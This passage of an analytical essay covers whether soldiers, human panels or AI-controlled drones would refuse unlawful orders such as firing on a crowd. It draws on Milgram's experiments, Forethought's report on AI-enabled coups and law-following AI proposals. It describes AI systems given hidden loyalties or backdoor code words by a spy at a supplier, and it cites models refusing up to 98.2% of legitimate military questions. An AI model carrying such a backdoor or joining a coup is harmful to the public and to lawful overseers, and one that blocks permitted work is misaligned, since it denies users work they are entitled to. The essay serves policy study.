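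The evidence is weaker than that account suggests. The main witness, Vadim Orlov, led a radio-intercept team on board, and his account became widely known only in 2002. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov's account describes a conversation more than a vote. Some fellow submariners doubted that Savitsky had come so close to firing, and it is unclear whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent at all. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself described a different danger, which arose after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

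If Orlov was right, Arkhipov's calm still affected the use of only one torpedo. Three other Soviet submarines in the area each carried one too, and nothing he did on B-59 could have stopped their captains from firing. An agent in his place could likewise have disabled only one submarine. Arkhipov was also on B-59 partly by luck, since as chief of staff of the submarine brigade he could have sailed on another boat.

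### How often people obey

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger on command. A man in a laboratory coat told each volunteer to give another man electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an actor. In the first published experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers, or 65%, went up to 450 volts.

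Milgram then varied the conditions, usually with 40 people in each group:

| Situation | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The victim is in another room | 65% |
| The volunteer must force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | 22.5% |
| Two other "volunteers", actually actors, refuse first | 10% |
| Somebody else gives the shocks while the volunteer does a related task | 92.5% |

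The last result is the most worrying for an automated force, where nearly everyone does a related task and nobody fires. The fourth suggests that refusal can spread, since very few people kept going after watching others stop. Researchers who later studied Milgram's records found that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, and that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. The true rate of obedience may therefore be lower than 65%.

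Soldiers and police have gone much further with real victims. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the roughly 500 men of a German police battalion that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the battalion killed at least 1,500 people. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. The battalion had far more men than it needed for the killing, so their refusals didn't prevent it.

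At My Lai in Vietnam, on 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers. Some members of the company refused to shoot, but this ended only their own part in the killing, and the others continued. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from outside the company, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He also helped to bring about a halt by reporting the killing over the radio, after which a superior ordered it to stop.

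Most American troops today say they would disobey an unlawful order. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty service members between 13 and 30 June 2025. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2025), only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) summarised the result as showing that 80% understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law, even against orders.

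Knowing about the duty to refuse unlawful orders is easier than recognising when it applies. When the researchers asked troops to describe unlawful orders, just over 40% gave specific examples and 26% mentioned harming civilians, according to Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?*. More might have agreed that harming civilians is unlawful if the question had mentioned it. But the researchers point out in Talking Points Memo that troops have little training in legal subtleties and are heavily conditioned to obey.

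Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the poll, said that whether troops would really disobey was "a murkier question". Milgram's work supports her caution. When he described his experiment to people and asked what they would do, they all predicted that they would stop before the end.

### A force that obeys one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that automation could remove the need for human cooperation. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines that obeyed one person replaced these soldiers, that person could seize power without persuading anyone.

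In Forethought's account, a military could build such a force without knowing it. In one scenario, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty, or someone could hack the robots. A coup wouldn't require automating the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

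As Forethought says, the argument depends on AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. A serious objection is that machines would still need people. In 2011 the US Air Force used about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Mechanics could stop repairing drones, programmers could refuse to change the software, and suppliers could withhold parts.

The people who maintain and program automated forces could make it hard to hold a country for months, but they might not stop a coup that takes one night. If a thousand drones are already charged and armed, a strike by every mechanic in the country won't ground them until they need repairs. The mechanics might not know they had something to refuse. A soldier in the square can see the crowd, but a mechanic who charged the batteries that morning may have thought they were for an exercise. Programmers have more power,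 but they would have to use it before the coup, when they might not suspect anything.

A new ruler would also need people to run the country after the coup. Quisling had a radio transmitter and German troops nearby, but his government lasted only six days. Forethought replies that AI could replace the civil servants and workers too. Replacing them would require machines that can do almost every job, whereas the first night of a coup requires only machines that can fight. The dangerous period may therefore come earlier, when a leader can seize a capital without soldiers but still needs civilians to govern.

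Another objection is that soldiers make coups as well as prevent them. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in those cases enough soldiers followed the plotters or stood aside. Drones that accepted orders only from lawful civilian leaders could make it harder for officers to seize power. Automation would then reduce the danger from officers but increase the danger from whoever controls the commands at the top.

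### How many people would replace an army

A state could try to recreate refusal with a panel of people who vote on whether to halt the force. Suppose that 40% of soldiers would refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and 5% would refuse an ordinary lawful order. To copy the army that fails when more than 30% refuse, about 30% of the panel should be enough to stop the drones. If the members resemble soldiers and decide independently, the results are:

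| Members | Votes needed to halt | Order to fire on a crowd stopped | Lawful order stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 66% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 6 | 87% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 30 | 98.5% | practically zero |

On these invented figures, a panel of 20 people does nearly as well as an army, and a foreign enemy would need to recruit six of them to halt the force. But clearing the square becomes far easier for a leader at home, who now needs only 15 obedient panel members instead of 7,000 willing soldiers.

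Who chooses the members therefore matters more than how many there are. If the leader fills 10 of the 20 seats with people who will never vote to halt, the chance of stopping the order to fire falls from 87% to 17%. If he fills 15 that way, the chance is zero. Courts, the legislature and the opposition could each choose some members instead. The state could also draw members by lot from serving troops, as courts draw jurors, and keep the names secret until the members are needed. The leader would then have little time to bribe or threaten them, and their judgments should be closer to those of the army they replace.

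Even an honest panel might refuse less often because its members would see the crowd on a screen. Milgram's volunteers obeyed more when the victim was in another room. If distance halved each member's chance of refusing, from 40% to 20%, a panel of 20 would stop the order only 20% of the time. Placing the members together and away from the leader might help, since Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the authority was absent or when others refused first.

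A panel would suit the use of drones at home better than a fast battle abroad, where the fuel trucks might be gone before twenty people had finished studying the video. Operators who could each stop only their own group of drones would act faster, and each would be more like a soldier who refuses and so withdraws only his own share of the force. But this arrangement would protect an unarmed crowd less than a panel would, because the groups whose operators obeyed might be enough to attack it.

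A secret ballot might also let panel members vote more freely. It would restore some of the protection that soldiers have when they resist an order by deliberately driving slowly or shooting badly. It would protect a bribed member too, but one bribed vote would not stop the force, because six are needed.

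## Whether the machines themselves should refuse orders

A state could build refusal into the drones instead of asking a panel to stand in for reluctant soldiers. Software on each drone would check every order to attack and block any that broke the law.

The case for letting machines refuse orders is strongest when people can't reach the weapon. Headquarters can't stop a drone while the enemy is jamming its communications, and nobody can recall a missile that has no link to its operator, but software on board would still work. It could also check each target in a fraction of a second, for hours, without lapses in attention. Unlike a person, it has no debts or captured relatives that an enemy could exploit. A leader who wants drones to clear a square couldn't sway the software with threats or promotions, and every drone sent there would carry the same check.

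On-board refusal would give the drivers of the fuel trucks less protection. If the software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, it will also classify the attack as lawful, so it will not refuse. The check would help only if it used different sensors or a different program from the one that picked the target. Machine refusal is therefore mainly useful against plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

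### From the ethical governor to law-following AI

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early version, the "ethical governor", in the late 2000s. It was separate software between the weapon and the program that chose attacks. Engineers would translate the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into formal constraints beforehand, so the governor would apply their reading of the law. It would block any attack that broke a constraint, unless a human operator overrode it by accepting responsibility.

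Newer proposals rely on AI that can read the law itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve their superiors loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. In one of its scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to assassinate an election rival. Human officers might refuse because they respected the law or feared prison, but agents loyal only to the president would have neither reason. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them any power.

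O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whose reading of the law an agent should follow. An agent that used its own judgment might act on a very eccentric interpretation. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But disputes over many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, but drones that had to accept his interpretation would obey any order he declared legal.

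Forethought combines refusal with limits on command. It proposes training military AI to comply with the law and refuse orders to break it. An AI system asked to help with a coup would refuse and alert independent outsiders. No one person could command enough weapons to seize power. Either each officer would control a small group of them, or several people would have to approve orders to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. People would also keep a remote off-switch that worked even if the AI hadn't learned the right behaviour.

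Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how an AI system should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims. A leader could also use AI to write legal arguments to persuade the weapons. One of Forethought's more speculative rules avoids some of these problems by forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. Software could apply that rule with less legal reasoning, but some cases would still be hard. Some citizens might fight for an invader, and a leader could claim that a crowd of citizens was full of foreign soldiers.

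### Who has the last word

Governments that promise to keep weapons under strict human command are unlikely to let a machine make the final decision. A general would also have good reason to avoid a weapon that might refuse to fire while the enemy was overrunning his troops.

Supporters of refusal can reply that the promise is mainly about machines that attack without orders, and a drone that can only decline never starts an attack. Navies have long fitted guns with cut-outs that stop them firing when they point at their own ship, and nobody thinks this undermines the captain's authority. But a cut-out only has to measure an angle, while a drone that refuses unlawful orders has to interpret the law. If it mistakenly refuses a lawful order, soldiers who were relying on it may die.

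Forethought expects some of this resistance. Today's military AI only follows instructions, it notes, with human operators responsible for obeying the law, and people may not trust a machine to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. According to ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), many states now agree that designers of military AI must consider the laws of war from the start. This is a much weaker commitment than letting machines refuse orders, since a drone can carry a map of hospitals without having the power to overrule its commander.

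The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how the United States might respond if a weapon refused an order, although the dispute was over a supplier's limits on how customers could use its model. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) describes a January memo in which the Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI regardless of the makers' usage policies, as long as it followed American law. An official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual guardrails for Pentagon work. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful purposes".

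A federal judge sided with Anthropic and called the government's conduct retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. But in September 2026 a court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Antipov (2026) in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие*. The Tech Policy Press commentary *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* argues that governments can simply seize the property of companies that object.

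Taken literally, "all lawful purposes" allows a machine that refuses only unlawful orders. The disagreement would be over who decides what is lawful. A department that won't let a supplier add its own limits will probably not let the supplier's software interpret the law either.

Anthropic's argument also poses a problem for supporters of machine refusal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. A source close to the company told Shah that these systems behave unpredictably in new situations. If so, they may also be too unreliable to decide which orders to refuse.

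### A thousand copies of one model

When a thousand soldiers receive an order, each decides separately whether to obey, but a thousand drones running the same model will usually all make the same decision. If an unusual phrase in a rightful order makes the model mistakenly refuse, the whole force may stay on the ground, just as the software faults discussed earlier made every drone attack the wrong vehicles.

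An enemy could deliberately cause the machines to refuse orders. A spy at the supplier might hide an instruction in the model that makes it refuse whenever a certain code word appears. A rule requiring three officials to agree to a halt would not prevent this, because the halt would not come from an official.

Forethought worries more about the opposite case, in which a hidden loyalty makes drones join a coup. It recommends buying from several suppliers, so that no single supplier's drones are enough to seize power. The suppliers would also need AI from different developers, or one corrupted model could affect all their products.

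Suppose four suppliers each provide 250 of a state's 1,000 drones, and an operation needs 700. The operation fails if the drones from at least two suppliers refuse. Suppose also that each supplier's model has a 5% chance of refusing a rightful order and a 90% chance of refusing an unlawful one:

| Source of the drones | Rightful order blocked | Unlawful order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 90% |
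| Four suppliers, independent errors | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| Four suppliers, half of each one's errors common to all | 2.9% | 95% |

If the suppliers' errors are independent, using four of them reduces both kinds of mistake, but much of the benefit disappears if they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors. On one set of test questions, a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. The study used ordinary test questions, and nobody knows whether models' refusals of military orders would overlap as much.

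Having several suppliers can make a small operation harder to prevent. A leader who needs only 250 drones to seize a parliament needs only one of the four suppliers' drones to obey. If each supplier's model has a 10% chance of obeying and the models err independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 34%, compared with 10% if a single model runs the whole force. With 20 suppliers of 50 drones each, the leader would need five of them, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Forethought's condition that no supplier provide enough drones for a coup therefore matters more than having several suppliers. Few countries, however, could find 20 suppliers.

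Different models might still rely on the same legal authority. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if a single district judge could change the law for every law-following system, one mistaken ruling would affect them all. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

### Pausing to ask another person

In a more modest design, a drone could hold its fire and question an order, but a person who had no part in giving the order would review the drone's reasons and make the final decision. This resembles a suggestion by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents could consult lawyers in hard cases.

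Suppose the drones question 90% of unlawful orders and 5% of rightful ones, as before. The second person upholds 70% of the justified objections and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| What the drones may do | Rightful order blocked | Unlawful order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse finally | 5% | 90% |
| Pause and ask a second person | 0.5% | 63% |

The second person makes the drones a tenth as likely to block a rightful order, but lets 37% of unlawful orders through instead of 10%. A leader who chose a compliant second person could get every unlawful order through. The second person should therefore be someone the leader doesn't control, like the panel members a legislature or court might choose.

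Governments would find this design easier to accept, because a person would still make the final decision. It would also leave a record of who overruled the drone and why. But it would need a working communications link and enough people to answer. If all 1,000 drones questioned their targets at once and each answer took five minutes, ten officers would need more than eight hours to respond. They could give one answer for the whole force if the drones objected to the order itself, but not if each questioned a different target.

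A state could combine the two designs. Drones could refuse the few orders that are obviously criminal, such as an order to kill prisoners, and no one could override the refusal. They would ask a person about doubtful orders, such as the one involving the fuel trucks. A commander would lose little from the first rule, since no lawful operation needs an obviously criminal order.

### Whether current models refuse unlawful orders

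Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading language models prompts that openly violated the laws of war. Most refused, though some explained their refusals less clearly or consistently than others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the test as one of the few published evaluations of language models against the laws of war.

The results are weak evidence of how armed drones would behave. The models were answering written prompts, not controlling weapons. The prompts were also openly unlawful, whereas a leader planning a massacre would probably describe the crowd as armed rebels and attach a legal opinion to the order.

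Other tests measure whether models know the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. The best models averaged about 95% and the weakest about 81%. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, and a drone would have to make that judgment.

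Johns and colleagues count any refusal to answer as a failure, since all their questions are legitimate. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who work for a company that makes military AI, found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that some models refused up to 98.2% of legitimate military questions selected as likely to provoke refusals. They want military models to have no refusals. Such results make a high refusal rate on unlawful prompts less impressive, because a model that refuses nearly everything military would score well even if it couldn't tell a lawful order from an unlawful one.

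AI companies' own safety tests have not filled this gap. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the companies set most of their own standards, and that the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or support for military decisions.

A more useful test would give a model pairs of orders that differed in one important fact, such as whether the people in the square were armed. It would measure how often the model obeyed the lawful order and refused the unlawful one. Testers would also need to run the test on the drone itself, where the model would have to work out that fact from a camera image.
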